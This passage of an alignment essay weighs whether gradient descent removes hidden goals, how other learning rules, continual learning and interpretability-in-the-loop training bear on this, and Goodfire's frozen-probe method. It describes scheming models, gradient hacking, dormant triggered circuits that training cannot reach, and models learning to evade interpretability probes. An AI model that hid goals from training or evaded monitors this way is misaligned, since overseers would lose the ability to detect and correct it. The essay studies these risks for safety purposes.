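Switching the other way, from a local rule to backpropagation, matters more for alignment. If engineers pretrained a digital model with a local rule, they could probably still fine-tune it with backpropagation, as long as its output was a differentiable function of its weights. This would not work on an analog device with unknown weights. The experiment is evidence only that the rules are compatible. Its networks learned to recognise the same ten classes in altered pictures, which is a much smaller change than removing an unwanted goal.

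### The argument that gradient descent removes unwanted goals

Some researchers argue that training by gradient descent also makes hidden goals unlikely. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose did so in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes them in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. If an AI secretly planned to kill its user, they wrote, "gradient descent will notice this and make it less likely", because training could turn the circuits behind the plot into circuits that improve performance. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) makes a similar case about gradient hacking, in which part of a network manipulates training to protect its own goal. The combined argument runs:

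1. Training changes every weight that affects the loss.
2. Each change follows the steepest way down, so a harmful part of the network cannot survive by being bundled with a useful one.
3. Circuits that serve an unwanted goal raise the training loss, or could lower it if they did something else.
4. Therefore training takes those circuits apart.

The second premise is easier to understand by comparing gradient descent with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that lower the loss. Suppose a random change to two weights raises the loss by 1 through the first weight and lowers it by 3 through the second. The genetic algorithm keeps both changes because the total loss has fallen by 2. Gradient descent calculates each weight's effect separately, so it moves the first weight the other way. Conjecture expects gradient hackers to appear more readily under weaker optimizers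 like the genetic algorithm.

Conjecture also lists ways that real training differs from ideal gradient descent. Engineers cap very large gradients and average over batches of examples, and some networks contain operations that block the gradient. The argument assumes that a model can't influence its future training data. That assumption fails in reinforcement learning, which developers use for much of their fine-tuning, because the model's actions determine what it learns from next.

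The third premise is the most doubtful. A model that pursues its goal only outside training produces the same outputs in training as a well-behaved model. If a hidden ReLU unit stays at zero for every training input, its incoming weights get no gradient because its slope is zero, and its outgoing weights get none because its activity is zero. The gradient won't change these weights unless changes elsewhere in the network activate the unit, and a rare phrase could activate it after deployment. Pope and Belrose's point about reusing circuits applies more strongly to circuits that are active during training.

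Byrnes objects that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, so the argument evidently fails for brains. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects instead that having a model's weights is far from understanding them. That is true, but the first two premises do not require understanding the weights, because software can compute a gradient without anyone knowing what a circuit does.

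#### Evidence about which solutions training finds

Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) offers further support. It responds to the argument that training will probably produce schemers, models that behave well only to gain power later, because many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on anything new, because far more possible networks do that than generalise.

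Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53 percent right on new data, where guessing would get 50. Many of these networks were close to the one that ordinary training found, which got 98.5 percent right. Ordinary training therefore does not pick at random among the networks that fit the data.

This is good evidence about accuracy on similar data, but weaker evidence about goals that would show only in unusual situations. Joe Carlsmith, whose report Belrose and Pope criticise, relies more on a looser argument. He says there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

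The experiment also used gradient descent, so its results may not hold for other learning rules. Direct feedback alignment, for example, favours solutions that match its random feedback weights, and these solutions may behave differently on new inputs from those that gradient descent finds.

### Which premises survive a change of rule

The table applies the first two premises to the loss at the output, in idealised versions of each rule.

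| Rule | Changes every weight that affects the loss? | Follows the steepest way down? |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation and its exact equivalents | Yes | Yes |
| Equilibrium propagation, small nudge | Yes, if the network settles fully | Nearly |
| Ordinary predictive coding | Only where the error arrives | No, though it can reach the same minima |
| Feedback alignment | Usually | No, and it sometimes goes uphill |
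| Forward-forward and block-local training | Only in the last layer or block | Elsewhere, only for a local loss |
| Plain Hebbian rules | No, because it has no such loss | No |

In deep predictive coding networks, the first premise can fail because the error fades before it reaches the early layers. Fine-tuning couldn't reach an unwanted circuit in those layers either. Conjecture says a gradient hacker is easy to construct when training cannot reach its circuitry.

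Feedback alignment updates the hidden weights but can move them the wrong way until the forward weights align with the feedback weights. An unwanted circuit could grow before then, although later training might remove it. Rules that send a single reward to the whole network have a milder version of this problem, because one lucky success strengthens everything that was active at the time, including harmful parts.

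Layer-wise objectives could make deception harder to remove but also harder to learn. Suppose the first block of a language model computes a feature that a later block uses to deceive people. The final loss can weaken the later block's use of the feature, but it cannot remove the feature from the first block, which is trained only on its own loss. The first block's loss also doesn't reward features that help only later blocks. This probably made Moon and colleagues' language models worse, but it could also make it harder for training to produce a deceptive plan that requires several blocks to work together.

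With plain Hebbian learning, a circuit strengthens because it is active, whether or not it does harm. Training neither selects against an unwanted goal nor rewards a network for appearing well behaved. Either pressure would come from a reward signal or output layer that developers added.

The choice among these rules doesn't affect the third premise, because an output-based objective can't correct an unwanted circuit that doesn't affect training outputs. All this reasoning concerns what the formulas permit, and experiments could test it. Researchers could train a network with backpropagation to misbehave whenever it sees a certain trigger, then fine-tune identical copies with different rules and measure how quickly the misbehaviour disappears. Cardoni and Leroux's networks would suit this experiment because they can be trained with either rule.

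### Testing a model that keeps learning

Safety testers usually examine a model with fixed weights and assume that users will get the same model. If the weights keep changing after release, the test results describe an earlier version of the model. Byrnes writes that once a brain-like AI does anything, even read the morning newspaper, earlier experiments on it are at least open to question.

Any learning rule can cause this if learning continues after the tests. Suppose testers approve the network from the worked example because its output for an input of 1 is 1, below a safety limit of 2. After release, w2 stays fixed and w1 keeps learning at a rate of 0.1. Under Hebb's rule, the output passes the limit the eighth time the network receives the input. Under backpropagation, if users supply a target of 3, the output passes the limit after two updates. If the developers freeze w1, the output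 stays at 1 whichever rule trained the network.

Local rules could still make the problem more common, since continual learning is one of the main reasons people give for wanting them. The Dragon Hatchling, a model trained by backpropagation, already updates its Hebbian memory as it processes text. Cardoni and Leroux propose predictive coding for devices that adapt after they leave the factory. But backpropagation could also make these adaptations in their comparison, and a device that used it would need the same new tests.

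Testers can check how learning changes a model by giving copies of it different experiences and examining each copy afterwards. They cannot test every sequence of experiences, since even ten lessons can come in 3.6 million orders. Developers could also limit how far the weights may drift before a new test, or return to an approved copy if something goes wrong. These precautions depend on being able to copy and reset the model. Pope and Belrose count that ability among the reasons AI is easier to control than people, and developers would lose much of it with an analog device that nobody can copy exactly.

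Freezing the weights is the simplest remedy, but it might remove the ability that made the system useful. Byrnes thinks that when a person works on a hard problem for ten minutes, changes to the brain in the first five minutes are essential to the thinking in the next five. If so, a brain-like AI with frozen weights might be unable to work through a hard problem.

### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI to work more like a brain than like today's language models. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* outlines his division of the brain into a part that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired part that supplies goals and rewards. An AI with this design would have an explicit reward function, and Byrnes considers it an unsolved problem to write a good one. He describes two rough plans in *My AGI safety research* (2025). Developers could shape the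 AI's desires directly, for example by making it want to follow the law, or give it a reward function inspired by human social instincts. He argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that aligning such agents is much harder than aligning current language models.

Byrnes's account mostly concerns what drives learning, not how errors reach the early weights. He suspects that people keep secret desires because their brains edit desires mainly by temporal-difference learning, which corrects a prediction of future reward when events turn out better or worse than predicted. He calls this method much cruder than gradient descent. But engineers often combine the two. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games at close to human level, computes a temporal-difference error and uses backpropagation to correct its network. A brain-like AI in Byrnes's sense could therefore learn by backpropagation,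 and his concerns about rewards and continual learning would still apply.

#### Training with an interpretability tool

Byrnes also sees in the brain a way to use interpretability during training, a practice many safety researchers consider dangerous. They fear that if developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects bad thoughts, the model will learn to have the same thoughts in a form the probe misses. In the worked network, for example, suppose an output of 1 is deceptive but useful for the task, and a probe reads the hidden activity of 0.5. If training penalises the probe's reading, it can halve w1 to 0.25 and double w2 to 4, which halves the reading without changing the output.

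In February 2026, Byrnes argued in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* that a brain-like design avoids the most obvious form of this failure. People feel compassion for a distant friend just because they believe the friend is suffering, so their reward system must respond to something inside their learned beliefs. He proposes that this works because the brain updates beliefs to predict events better and uses rewards to update only desires, which score each thought or plan as good or bad. In the worked network, w1 would learn only from predictions and w2 only from rewards. A penalty could then lower w2 but not weaken the hidden activity that the probe measures.

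Byrnes soon corrected part of this. If the AI happens to think of a deceptive plan that the probe misses, the reward will still make it repeat that plan, and it may reach such a plan gradually through others that partly evade the probe. He still considers the design "much less obviously doomed" than penalising a language model through a probe. One commenter suggested applying such penalties only to the weights responsible for a language model's desires, but noted that these may not be separate from its other weights. Another doubted that the brain has a system of this kind for anything as complex as caring about other people's mental states.

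The separation does not require a biologically plausible rule, since a programmer can block the gradient between the two parts of an ordinary network. But Conjecture names blocked gradients as a place where gradient hackers might form, because training on the output can't change the part of the network behind the block. Byrnes's design would keep the reward from distorting the beliefs, but also from removing anything harmful that formed among them.

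### Goodfire's use of backpropagation

Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, wants to guide what a model learns from each example. Thomas McGrath describes the plan in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. In his example, a model trained on text that solves simple mathematics problems in pirate speech would learn both the mathematics and the speech. For each feature a sparse autoencoder has found, the method measures how strongly the gradient points in that feature's direction, weighted by how active the feature is. Developers could then keep the mathematics and discard the pirate speech.

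Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, because the model learns pirate speech through other directions. McGrath's principle is to avoid fighting backpropagation and to use methods that training does not push the model to get around. In one experiment, Goodfire used a probe for hallucinations, or invented facts, to set the rewards for reinforcement learning, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model being trained could therefore lower the probe's reading only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own internal activity. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model.

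*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* repeats the warning that training against an interpretability tool eventually degrades it, though its author is unsure whether choosing among parts of the gradient avoids the problem. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that safety researchers already use model internals in training and need to study the practice to learn whether it would help. McGrath suggests using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. He admits this separation has limits because the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent information, so a model that evaded one might also evade another.

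Choosing among parts of the gradient would be harder under some other learning rules. In predictive coding, developers might be able to sort each layer's prediction errors by feature in the same way, but in block-local training they would have to do it separately for every block, and a plain Hebbian update has no error to sort. The frozen probe is easier to transfer because it only scores the text, and any rule that learns well from rewards could use that score.
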